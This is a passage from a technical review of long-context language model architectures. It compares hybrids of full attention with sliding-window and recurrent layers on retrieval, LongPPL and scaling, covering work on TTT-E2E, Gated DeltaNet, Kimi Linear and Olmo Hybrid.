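Recurrent layers did help retrieve one kind of hidden item inside the window, a long random identifier. At 8K, Gated DeltaNet copied it correctly 91% of the time, compared with 57% for the sliding window alone and 64% for full attention. By 128K, Gated DeltaNet's score had fallen to 3%, while full attention still scored 64%.

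The 5:1 hybrid's result is harder to explain. It found only 21% of passkeys at 128K, even though its full-attention layers can reach every token, so keeping some full attention does not guarantee retrieval. Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid, with just four full-attention layers, answered phone-book questions perfectly at even greater length. The 5:1 hybrid may have needed more training on long texts or different fine-tuning settings.

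Too little relevant training could also explain the recurrent layers' failure. Allen-Zhu's linear models had no attention layers to rely on during a trillion tokens of training, and the best of them found a conspicuous number at 8K every time, though they had trouble with birth years in ordinary sentences. More recently, *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports that models of up to 1.3B parameters, trained from scratch, found over 90% of passkeys at eight times their training context. A fixed-size memory can evidently hold a passkey if the model learns to store it there.

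In *Anchor*, William, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such a memory can contribute to retrieval in only a few layers. They converted Llama 3.1 8B to use sliding windows and test-time training, then disabled the new memory one layer at a time on a recall test with 32K tokens. Only the first two and last four of the 32 layers mattered much. Disabling the memory in all six raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to 488. Forgetting alone can't explain so large an increase, which suggests that the model had also come to depend on the memory in those layers for ordinary prediction.

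### Lower loss without the passkey

TTT-E2E can have lower loss than full attention at every position and still miss 94% of the passkeys at 128K because the loss at each position is an average over many books. Nearly all of the tokens at position 100,000, for example, depend on grammar, style, subject and recent events. A character who matters in a chapter has usually been named within the last 8K tokens. Very few predictions depend on an exact detail from 90,000 tokens earlier, and adapting the weights to a book can slightly improve all the others.

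If one token in 1,000 depends on a detail that has left the window, and full attention gives that token a probability of 90% while TTT-E2E gives it 1%, the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of one token in 200 shows that these failures add only 0.0045 to TTT-E2E's average loss. That is less than a third of its average lead. The failures could partly explain why the lead is so small near the end of the context, where the most text has left the window.

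The updates also preserve general patterns better than details. Each one averages the gradient over 1,000 tokens, so a passkey of a few digits contributes little to it, and at 128K more than a hundred further updates can follow. Training on books barely rewards retaining a number that never appears again. Loss by position showed the plateau in the old LSTMs because they had stopped benefiting from distant text altogether, but it is much less sensitive to lost details when a model retains the gist.

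NVIDIA compares TTT-E2E to a brain and retrieval systems to a notepad, and argues that the brain matters more for productivity. This is reasonable for tasks such as continuing a novel. But to work on a program that has to call a function by its exact name, or a contract that defines a term on page 3, the model would need retrieval, through either full-attention layers or an external search tool.

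### Does memory have to grow with the text?

The passkey results concern particular models. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, offer a general argument that no memory of fixed size can keep up with language indefinitely. They cut a text of $L$ tokens in half and ask how much the first half, $X$, helps in predicting the second half, $Y$. The measure is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from knowing $X$:

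$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)\sim L^{\beta}$$

$H$ is entropy, the total loss a perfect predictor would have over the tokens. Under a long-standing conjecture about language, $H$ grows as length to the power $\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues estimated $H$ on old books and Wikipedia using large language models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and saw such growth over thousands of tokens.

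By the time a model reaches the second half, everything it knows about the first half, apart from the current token, is in its memory $z$. It therefore can't use more information than the memory holds:

$$I_{\text{model}}(X;Y)\le C\cdot\dim(z)+\log M$$

where $\dim(z)$ is the number of values in the memory, $C$ is a constant that depends on numerical precision, and $M$ is the vocabulary size. To capture all the dependence between the halves at every length, the memory has to grow at least as fast as $L^{\beta}$. Full attention meets this condition automatically, because its KV cache grows in proportion to $L$. A recurrent model can meet it only if a larger model, with a larger state, takes over as texts get longer, and that uses up some of the savings.

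Earlier estimates of $\beta$ range from about 0.5 to 0.95. Going from 8K to 128K tokens would therefore require 4 to 14 times as much memory, compared with 16 times for a KV cache. If $\beta$ is well below 1, a memory that grows more slowly than the KV cache could in principle be enough.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it sets no limit at any particular length. TTT-E2E's state holds 346 million numbers at 32 bits each, enough to encode a text of 128K random tokens about 5,000 times over. So the theorem doesn't explain the missing passkeys, just as counting bits didn't explain the failures on birth years. The theorem also doesn't estimate how much a model can store and read back in practice.

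*L²M* measures something closer to this, though only up to 4,096 tokens. On artificial data with the same kind of power-law growth, the error of GPT-2 transformers stayed steady as texts got longer, while small Mamba and Mamba-2 models got worse and larger ones did better. On books, a 125M GPT-2 and a 130M Mamba performed about equally at early positions, but the transformer did better at later ones. A 355M GPT-2 did worse than a 790M Mamba at early positions but matched it by the end. Chen and colleagues caution that this doesn't make Mamba the worse architecture, because a larger Mamba may still need less compute than a smaller transformer on long texts.

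Tandon and colleagues tested the effect of state size at much longer contexts by varying how many of the 760M TTT-E2E model's 24 layers changed as it read. With one or three changing layers, the model fell behind full attention as context grew to 128K. With six, which gave it a state of 88 million numbers, it kept up, and using twelve brought almost no further gain. More changing layers also mean deeper updates, so state size may not be the only cause. But the result fits the idea that each context length requires a certain amount of usable memory, and a fixed state of 88 million numbers was enough for predicting books up to 128K.

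## Which layers carry long-range information in hybrid models

Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid retrieved long-range information reliably with only a few full-attention layers, but Tandon and colleagues' 5:1 hybrid did not. The results probably differ because the full-attention layers learned different things, and the layers around them may influence what they learn. In June 2026, Qiao and colleagues tested this influence by training hybrids that differ only in their efficient layers.

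The researchers compared a full-attention transformer with six hybrids in which every other layer keeps full attention. The remaining layers in each hybrid use either sliding-window attention, with a window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, or one of three recurrent designs: Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet or Lightning Attention (which decays its state at a fixed rate). The models have 15, 31, 65 or 104 million parameters outside the embedding table. The researchers trained them on 16K-token sequences from an equal mix of long and short documents, at six budgets from 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. At 477 million parameters, they trained only the full-attention model and the hybrid with 128-token windows, at 100 and 200 tokens per parameter.

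All the hybrids used a learning rate and batch size that had worked well for full attention. To keep the parameter counts close, the researchers also removed the short convolutions from Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet and shrank their states. Both choices probably put the recurrent hybrids at some disadvantage.

### How LongPPL selects its tokens

Qiao and colleagues measured ordinary loss on web documents from C4 and long-range prediction with LongPPL, a measure that Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025. LongPPL starts with a reference model, here Llama 3.1 8B, which predicts every token of a long government report twice. Once it has all the preceding text, and once only a nearby chunk. Token $x_t$ counts as a key token if

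$$\ell_{\text{chunk}}(x_t)-\ell_{\text{full}}(x_t)>2\quad\text{and}\quad \ell_{\text{full}}(x_t)<2$$

where $\ell$ is the reference model's loss on that token. Under the first condition, distant text must make the right token more than 7.4 times as probable. The second removes tokens to which the reference model gives a probability below 13.5% even with the whole text. LongPPL is then the tested model's perplexity on the set $K$ of key tokens alone:

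$$\text{LongPPL}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t\in K}\ell_{\text{model}}(x_t)\Big)$$

On average, 78 of a report's 13,317 tokens qualify, or about one in 170, which is too few to show up in ordinary loss.

LongPPL uses a full-attention model to choose the key tokens, so it measures how well other designs match full attention's use of distant text. It barely reflects the small, general gains that TTT-E2E gets from adapting its weights to a book.

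### Equal loss, unequal LongPPL

Qiao and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law to each architecture using the three smallest model sizes, checked the fits on the 104M models, and used them to predict results at 477M parameters. The loss curves of all seven architectures nearly coincide at every training budget. The LongPPL curves start far apart, with the models that use 2,048-token windows clearly worst, and converge as training continues.

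The curves are shown only in charts, without exact values, but a smaller experiment that reports its numbers shows a similar pattern. The researchers trained the 15M Gated DeltaNet hybrid with and without its short convolution, which mixes each token with its closest neighbours, much as Allen-Zhu's Canon layers do.

| Tokens per parameter | Loss, with convolution | Loss, without | LongPPL, with | LongPPL, without |
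|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.336 | 4.368 | 80.8 | 91.4 |
| 200 | 4.163 | 4.179 | 19.2 | 25.0 |
| 500 | 4.014 | 4.028 | 12.9 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.929 | 3.942 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

The convolution lowers the loss slightly at every training budget. Its advantage in LongPPL is large at 200 tokens per parameter but disappears by 500, so it helps the model learn to use distant text sooner, not better. A comparison that ended early would not have shown that the advantage was temporary.

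The overlap in ordinary loss is weak evidence about how well the models use long-range information. The median C4 test document has 269 tokens, so a window of 512 or 2,048 tokens covers most documents completely. On those documents, a window layer does the same computation as a full-attention layer, so the window limit could hardly have affected these hybrids' loss.

### Cutting off each type of layer

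Qiao and colleagues tested which layers supply distant information by limiting one type of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,048 tokens in the longest-trained 104M models. They masked older tokens in attention layers and reset the state of recurrent layers to zero at regular intervals, so that it held information from only the last 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers raised LongPPL sharply in every hybrid, while limiting the efficient layers barely changed it.

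The second half of this test is informative only for the recurrent hybrids, whose states could in principle have held older information but apparently held little that was useful. The result for the three sliding-window hybrids was predictable, since none of their windows was longer than 2,048 tokens to begin with.

Those states were very small, however. In the 104M Mamba-2 hybrid, each state has 768 × 16 = 12,288 numbers, while a full-attention layer in the same model adds 256 numbers to its cache with every token. The cache reaches the size of the state after 48 tokens, compared with 512 tokens in Allen-Zhu's 8B models. Distant details would have been hard to keep in a state that small, even if the model had learned to use it for that.

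Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, ran a stronger version of the test from October 2026. They trained hybrids on 4K-token sequences, with three efficient layers for each full-attention layer and the recurrent layers at their usual settings. They then ran the models on longer prompts while limiting each recurrent layer's memory to about 4K tokens. The limit raised a 776M Gated DeltaNet hybrid's score at finding a number hidden in ordinary prose from 2% to 96% at 16K tokens, and from 0% to 53% at 64K. Also sharpening the attention scores in the full-attention layers raised the 64K score to 90%. If the recurrent layers had been carrying the number, shortening their memory should have made retrieval worse. Their states, run far beyond the training length, seem to have interfered with the full-attention layers that did carry it.

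Qiao and colleagues also looked for the layer where the answer becomes available. They hid one of eight possible numbers in a 16K-token prompt and trained a simple classifier to identify the number from each layer's output at the final token of the question. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The table gives the classifier's accuracy at six of the 18 layers. In the hybrids, the odd-numbered layers have full attention.

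| Model | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-token windows | 33% | 77% | 62% | 76% | 69% | 85% |
| Lightning Attention | 23% | 67% | 65% | 89% | 80% | 82% |
| Mamba-2 | 14% | 17% | 15% | 62% | 54% | 78% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 27% | 74% | 64% | 60% | 58% | 78% |
| Full attention throughout | 17% | 48% | 95% | 93% | 92% | 90% |

In the hybrids, every large jump in accuracy comes at a full-attention layer, and each efficient layer in between lowers accuracy a little. Layer 11 of the Gated DeltaNet hybrid is the only full-attention layer here that does not raise accuracy.

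Another result from Liu and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. In hybrids that split the heads of every layer equally between full attention and an efficient type, they added random noise to one group of heads at a time. Noise in the efficient heads lowered scores on 4K-token retrieval and reasoning tasks more than noise in the full-attention heads, even when the efficient heads had 128-token windows, which cannot reach most of a 4K prompt. The test therefore measures how much the model depends on those heads for any purpose, including reading the question and writing out the digits. Liu and colleagues conclude that full attention locates distant text coarsely and relies on the other heads to filter out noise. This is compatible with Qiao and colleagues' result, but it suggests that the efficient layers are not dispensable.

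### Why a larger window slows learning

A retrieval head is an attention head that puts much of its attention on the tokens that state an earlier fact when the model has to repeat it. Qiao and colleagues identified the two strongest retrieval heads in each trained 104M hybrid and used saved checkpoints to see when they formed. In the hybrid with 2,048-token windows, these heads spread their attention widely for much longer, and their weights approached their final values more slowly. In a separate run of 4,000 training steps, the strongest retrieval head in that hybrid received almost no useful training signal for about the first 1,500 steps, although the model's other heads showed no such delay.

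The researchers call this "Large-Window Laziness" and attribute it to competition between layers. Suppose a report introduces an official by name and mentions her again 1,000 tokens later. With 2,048-token windows, a window layer can find the first mention and the model predicts the name correctly, which leaves little error to train the full-attention layers. With 128-token windows, only a full-attention layer can find the first mention directly. A head that learns to match names 1,000 tokens apart can probably match them 10,000 tokens apart too, so the smaller window gives the full-attention layers many more training examples of the same skill. Dependencies beyond 2,048 tokens are too rare for those layers to learn it quickly from them. The 8B model that Qiao and colleagues examined was barely sensitive to individual tokens that far back.

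This would also explain the poor retrieval of Tandon and colleagues' 5:1 hybrid. Its windows covered the whole text in pretraining, so its window layers and full-attention layers did the same computation for about 95% of training. The model could therefore learn retrieval in any layer, including the window layers, which later could not reach most of a 128K prompt. Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid had no window layers, and its Mamba-2 layers were bad at retrieval, so its four attention layers had to learn retrieval from the start of training. Nobody has tested this explanation on those two models.

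Evidence from larger models supports the basic effect. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Stanford, introduced a hybrid named SambaY. Its first half combines Mamba layers with sliding windows and ends in a single full-attention layer, whose cache later layers reuse. The researchers trained 1B models of several designs on 32K sequences, with windows from 64 to 2,048 tokens, and tested them on a phone book with 1,850 entries. SambaY and a transformer that mixed windows with full attention both did best with a window of 256 tokens, while another hybrid did best at 1,024. That hybrid's best window was 2,048 when the researchers packed documents into training sequences differently, so the best window does not depend on architecture alone.

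The best window size also changes during training. Liu and colleagues first pretrained their window hybrids on 4K sequences, where smaller windows led to better results on longer prompts. When they continued training on 32K sequences with windows from 128 to 4,096 tokens, 2,048 worked best at both 376M and 776M parameters. Continued training with the original 128-token windows changed the window layers much more than the full-attention layers, and it mostly improved predictions early in the text. Presumably the small windows had already provided their benefit during pretraining. Qiao and colleagues trained on 16K sequences from the start, so their advice to use small windows applies mainly to the first stage of the more usual two-stage recipe.

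### Full attention without position encoding

Most current transformers encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text, so the attention score between two tokens depends on both their content and the distance between them. Several groups have found that hybrids retrieve better when the full-attention layers omit this rotation, which is called NoPE, for "no position encoding". The window layers keep the rotation, so the model still encodes the order of nearby words.

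Qiao and colleagues tried this on the hybrid with 128-token windows, training each model on about 100 billion tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent. The retrieval average covers eight needle-in-a-haystack tasks from RULER.

| Test | Full attention | 128-token hybrid | Same hybrid with NoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, 104M, 16K | 36.0 | 49.6 | 67.8 |
| Retrieval, 477M, 16K | 67.1 | 65.9 | 82.3 |
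| Retrieval, 477M, 32K | 62.6 | 60.2 | 70.4 |
| Finding several values for one key, 477M, 16K | 36.3 | 44.1 | 85.5 |
| Finding the most frequent words, 477M, 16K | 40.2 | 35.0 | 0.5 |
| 19 short benchmarks, 477M | 40.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 |

The retrieval gain is larger than any difference between the two models with ordinary position encoding at 477M, and scores on short benchmarks do not fall. Retrieval probably improves because a head without the rotation scores a matching name the same way at any distance, so it has less to learn. Liu and colleagues found the same benefit in hybrids with windows and with recurrent layers, at up to 1B parameters.

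The collapse on frequent words deserves more attention than Qiao and colleagues give it. That task requires the model to count words across the whole prompt, and NoPE hurt performance at both model sizes and at 32K. Models this small do badly on such tasks anyway, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. But Liu and colleagues also found a limit to how much position encoding to remove, since removing it from one in four heads usually worked better than removing it from half or three quarters.

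### How many full-attention layers recall needs

Half of the layers in these hybrids have full attention, far more than one would choose for efficiency. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied this share across 72 models with six kinds of recurrent layer. They trained 36 models with 340 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, and 36 with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Some models had no full attention, and others had one full-attention layer for every 24, 12, 6 or 3 recurrent layers.

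At 1.3B parameters, the average score on six standard benchmarks stayed close to 0.55–0.57 whatever the ratio of recurrent to full-attention layers, but RULER scores varied with the ratio. Models without full attention scored about 0.1 to 0.35 on RULER, depending on the type of recurrent layer, while the transformer scored about 0.42. Going from one full-attention layer per 24 recurrent layers to one per 3 nearly doubled recall, and by then most designs matched or beat the transformer. Kimi Linear, a much larger hybrid, uses the same three-to-one ratio. All these tests used contexts of at most 4,096 tokens, so they don't show whether longer texts need more full attention.

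In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with Mamba-2, training 1B-parameter models on 60 billion tokens with a sequence length of 8K.

| Full-attention layers | Mamba-2 layers | Loss | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 2.750 | 52.0% |
| 7 | 7 | 2.725 | 54.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 2.733 | 54.0% |
| 2 | 11 | 2.735 | 53.3% |
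| 1 | 12 | 2.741 | 53.1% |
| 0 | 13 | 2.758 | 52.3% |

Every mixture beat both pure designs, but the whole table spans only 0.033 in loss, so a developer judging by loss alone might well drop the last attention layer. Bae and colleagues did not report recall at every ratio, but they fine-tuned three of these designs on reading tasks. On TriviaQA, which comes with long supporting documents, the model without full attention scored 36.5, the one with two full-attention layers 51.7, and the transformer 51.9. On SQuAD, where the passages are short, all three scored about 55. Full attention in two of 13 layers therefore nearly closed a 15-point gap on TriviaQA that was barely visible in the loss.

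The position of the full-attention layers also matters. When Bae and colleagues used a single full-attention layer, loss was lowest with that layer in the middle of the network and highest with it near the front. This fits the classifier results above, in which the answer appeared about halfway through the network. A query has to encode what information to retrieve, and early layers have not computed that yet. Yarden and colleagues found the same delay in Mamba-2's gates.

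One result from Bae and colleagues suggests that full-attention layers aren't the only ones that carry long-range information. Their model with three full-attention layers and 13 layers limited to windows of roughly 500 tokens had trouble finding needles outside those windows, whereas the Mamba-2 hybrid, with only two full-attention layers, found needles at up to about 1.5 times its training length.

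### Do the hybrids really converge?

Qiao and colleagues would attribute such differences to speed of learning. In their account, hybrids with the same full-attention layers eventually reach the same long-context ability, and the efficient layers only determine how soon. The evidence that the hybrids learn at different speeds is stronger than the evidence that they eventually reach the same ability.

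All of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 500 million non-embedding parameters, trained on at most about 100 billion tokens. For the slowest design, which uses 2,048-token windows, convergence at 477M parameters is predicted from models no larger than 65M. Models with similar LongPPL can still differ in retrieval. At 104M parameters and the largest training budget, the hybrid with 128-token windows scored 49.6 on the retrieval tasks, while the transformer scored 36.0.

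The formula also limits what the fits can show. Qiao and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' law without the unavoidable loss $E$. At a fixed model size, the term for limited model size acts as a floor, so the curves for different hybrids could have levelled off at different losses. They did not, which counts in favour of convergence. But as model size and data grow together, every architecture's loss approaches zero under this formula, so the fits can't show a lasting difference between architectures.

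Wang and colleagues' results suggest that some differences last when full attention is scarcer. RetNet, a recurrent layer whose memory fades at a fixed rate, had near-zero recall even in hybrids after 100 billion training tokens. Lightning Attention uses the same rule, but Qiao and colleagues' hybrids with it converged with the others. Either full attention in half the layers can make up for a poor recurrent layer and full attention in a quarter cannot, or the RetNet hybrids needed more training. They had 77 training tokens per parameter, fewer than any model in Qiao and colleagues' study, but about as many total tokens as the longest-trained models there. It is unknown whether the delay depends on tokens per parameter or total tokens, and for a large model, this determines whether the delay matters.

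*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* reports a permanent advantage for its own design, SambaY. The researchers trained SambaY and a transformer at five sizes up to 3.4 billion parameters, on about 100 tokens per parameter. They fitted each architecture's loss with a power law in compute plus a constant unavoidable loss, as Gundlach and colleagues did for LSTMs. The unavoidable loss was 0.58 for SambaY and 0.64 for the transformer, and they interpret SambaY's lower value as a sign of better scaling potential.

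The gap between the fitted loss floors of SambaY and the transformer is too small to be reliable evidence. Each curve fits three constants to only five points, and the floors, near 0.6, are far below the loss of any model in the study. In Beck and colleagues' xLSTM fits, changing only the fitting settings moved the floor by 0.13, twice the gap between SambaY and the transformer. The SambaY curves fit almost perfectly within the measured range, but that does not make the floors much more certain. The models also trained on 4K-token sequences, so even a real advantage in this loss would be little evidence of how well a model uses distant text.

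The same researchers tested convergence more directly by holding the models at 1 billion parameters and increasing the training data from 100 to 600 billion tokens. The transformer's loss was clearly higher than the hybrids' throughout, but the floor of its fitted loss curve, 1.82, was nearly identical to theirs, which suggests that it would catch up with enough data. Qiao and colleagues also found that the models converge with training, but they saw no gap in ordinary loss at any budget, perhaps because they had stripped down their recurrent layers.

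Retrieval scores varied widely among the SambaY models. After 40 billion tokens of training on 32K sequences, 1B variants that differed mainly in the efficient layers of their first half scored from 12.5% to 89.8% on the phone-book task. The lowest-scoring variant used Mamba layers without sliding-window attention, and the highest-scoring one replaced those Mamba layers with Gated DeltaNet. These two variants averaged 51.9% and 51.8%, respectively, on short-context benchmarks.

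## Two hybrids that beat their baselines: Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid

Two teams have tested hybrids against their own transformers in large training runs, and both hybrids performed better. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a design from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its models' training data and code. Both hybrids have three recurrent layers for every full-attention layer.

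Kimi Linear's baseline has full attention in every layer, but Olmo Hybrid's main baseline, Olmo 3 7B, has it in only a quarter of its layers and uses sliding windows in the rest. Olmo Hybrid's best-known results therefore show an improvement over another efficient architecture rather than over a model with full attention throughout.

### A separate rate of forgetting for each channel

Kimi Linear's recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), changes one part of Gated DeltaNet. It replaces the single factor that fades a head's state with a vector of factors $\alpha_t$, one for each of the key's 128 dimensions:

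$$S_t=S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\big(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big)+\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

$\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ is a matrix with those factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If all the factors are equal, the formula reduces to Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out. With separate factors, one head can forget at different rates in different dimensions. A dimension with a factor of 0.9999 keeps 45% of its content after 8,000 tokens, while one with a factor of 0.999 keeps almost none.

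Replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA seems to help outside Moonshot too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's model, describes tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters in which the change lowered the loss by about 0.02.

Every fourth layer in Kimi Linear uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), a form of full attention that stores a compressed version of each token's keys and values. These layers have no position encoding, so the KDA layers have to encode word order. Zhang and colleagues chose this ratio by training small models with equal compute and comparing their perplexity on training text and on quite different validation text.

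| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full attention throughout) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

The hybrid fits its training text equally well with three or seven KDA layers per full-attention layer, but does worse on the validation text with seven. With 15, it does worse on the validation text than full attention.

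### Kimi Linear against full attention

For the scaling laws, Zhang and colleagues trained five sizes of each architecture, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, on 39 to 128 billion tokens. All were mixture-of-experts models with a context length of 4,096 tokens. The researchers tuned the training settings for the full-attention models and reused them unchanged for the hybrids, which probably favours full attention slightly.

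Based on the fitted curves, full attention needs about 1.16 times as much compute as Kimi Linear to reach the same loss. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, Kimi Linear's loss is about 0.7% lower at equal compute. The largest run used less than ten times the compute of the smallest, so the fits can't reliably distinguish a constant offset from a difference in exponents.

Part of the advantage may come from doing less attention computation. By the formula given earlier, attention adds 10–12% to the other operations in these models at 4K tokens, and the hybrid avoids about three quarters of that. If the compute count includes attention, this saving could account for about half of the 1.16× advantage, and it would be smaller in larger models at the same context length.

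In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained Kimi Linear alongside a full-attention model and a second hybrid that used Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA. Each model had 48 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token, and was trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. After pretraining, Kimi Linear beat full attention on 13 of 14 short-context benchmarks and tied on the other. It scored 73.8 on MMLU and 51.0 on the harder MMLU-Pro, compared with 71.6 and 47.2 for full attention. After the same instruction tuning, it led on 10 of 12 benchmarks.

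Several of these gaps are below one point, and each architecture was trained only once. Still, the consistency is hard to dismiss, because Kimi Linear had no clear weak area. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid did less well, beating full attention on eight of the 14 pretraining benchmarks and losing on six. The case for replacing three quarters of the attention layers therefore depends on which recurrent layer replaces them.

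### Results at 128K tokens

The researchers extended all the models to longer contexts after pretraining and tested them at 128K tokens. They also trained a version of Kimi Linear with ordinary rotary position encoding in its full-attention layers.

| Test at 128K | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear with rotary encoding | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
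| MRCR (telling apart similar items in a long chat) | 22.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 29.6 |
| RepoQA (finding code from a description) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| LongBench v2 (questions on long documents) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.0 |
| Frames (combining facts from several articles) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| Average of all eight scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear has the best average, but full attention leads on three of the eight scores, including the two that most resemble working with real documents. Those leads are all under two points, much smaller than full attention's deficits on MRCR and RepoQA.

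In the column with rotary encoding, the hybrid's average is slightly below full attention's. The gain at 128K comes from removing rotary encoding, which Qiao and colleagues also found to improve retrieval in much smaller hybrids. The recurrent layers still contribute to the gain, because they make it practical to leave position encoding out of the other layers.

### Reinforcement learning, memory and speed

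Zhang and colleagues then trained the full-attention model and Kimi Linear further with reinforcement learning on mathematics, using the same algorithm and settings for both. In this training, a model generates solutions and is reinforced for the ones that reach the right answer. Kimi Linear's accuracy on the training problems rose faster, and the gap widened over time. It also improved more on two test sets, MATH500 and AIME 2025. This is useful evidence because the training involves long generated solutions, a setting that pretraining loss doesn't cover, but it comes from a single pair of runs on one subject.

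The efficiency gains come largely from the 3:1 design, which shrinks the KV cache by up to 75%. *Kimi Linear* reports that both architectures process prompts of 4K to 16K tokens in similar times, but the hybrid is 2.3 times faster at 512K tokens and 2.9 times faster at 1 million.

With a context of 1 million tokens, Kimi Linear generated each token in 1.84 milliseconds, 6.3 times faster than full attention. Its cache is a quarter of the size, which can account for at most a fourfold speed-up. The rest comes from using the saved memory to serve more conversations at once, so a user running one conversation should expect a smaller gain.

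### Kimi K3

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a larger model based on KDA. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and a context length of 1 million tokens. The model has 58 times the total parameters and about 35 times the active parameters of the models in the controlled comparison. Three of every four attention layers still use KDA, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

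The report's abstract states that K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, Kimi K2, which had full attention. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of changing the attention, because the abstract attributes the gain to KDA together with new connections between layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training methods and data. The abstract mentions no full-attention model of K3's size trained as a control.

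K3 shows that a company can train a 3:1 hybrid at frontier scale and get a very strong model. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had the opposite experience, which made it reasonable to worry that hybrids break down in large models. K3's success counts against that worry. But the evidence that KDA beats full attention under equal conditions still comes from the 48-billion-parameter models.

### Olmo 3 7B already uses sliding windows

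Olmo 3 7B, the baseline for Olmo Hybrid's main results, uses sliding-window attention with a window of 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. Merrill and colleagues kept the full-attention layers and replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet. They also reduced the number of heads from 32 to 30, narrowing the model slightly to keep its size and training speed close to the baseline's. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3.

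The memory in the replaced layers shrank by a factor of about 60. Olmo 3 gives every query head its own keys and values, so a full window holds 2 × 4,096 × 32 × 128 numbers, or about 34 million per layer. The state of a Gated DeltaNet layer has 30 heads of 96 × 192 numbers, or about 0.55 million.

Olmo 3's attention windows change nothing on texts shorter than 4,096 tokens, which include most web documents and benchmark prompts. Comparing a model with Olmo 3 on pretraining loss or MMLU is therefore close to comparing it with full attention. The windows matter more on long prompts, where three quarters of Olmo 3's layers can't attend directly to most of the text.

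### Half the tokens for the same MMLU score

Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3's final MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens, and its final loss on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, with 35% fewer. On six other benchmarks, it needed 19% to 58% fewer tokens to match Olmo 3. The two models trained at about the same speed, so the reductions in computing time were similar.

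At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was ahead on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but slightly behind on code and general question answering. It led in all five areas after further training on selected data.

The comparison is unusually well matched for models of this size, but architecture wasn't the only difference. Olmo Hybrid used an improved mix of training data made for the 32B version of Olmo 3. In an early trial with the 7B model's data, Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends, but only for the beginning of training. A better mix could itself raise MMLU scores, so the 49% figure is less certain than the direction of the result. The later stage also used more heavily filtered data, doubled the batch size, and merged two separate runs.

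The learning-rate schedules also differed, but this probably put the hybrid at a disadvantage, because its learning rate was still well above its final value halfway through the run.

### Scaling runs up to 1 billion parameters

The researchers also trained a transformer, a linear model and a 3:1 hybrid at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and settings. They measured each model at 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. The transformer seems to have had full attention in every layer, because *Olmo Hybrid* lists it as 100% attention and the formula for its compute uses the full sequence length for every layer. However, Merrill and colleagues describe it as based on Olmo 3 and don't state outright that they removed Olmo 3's attention windows.

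They fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, $L=E+A/N^\alpha+B/D^\beta$, twice. They first let every constant vary. The exponents for model size ($\alpha$) and data ($\beta$) were 0.252 and 0.213 for the transformer and 0.226 and 0.219 for the hybrid, but the error ranges were too wide to show a difference between the architectures. They then set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture.

| Second fit | Transformer | Hybrid |
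|---|---|---|
| $B$ (data term) | 94.9, interval 88.7–102.0 | 83.7, interval 80.2–87.1 |
| $A$ (model-size term) | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| $E$ (unavoidable loss) | 1.569 | 1.597 |

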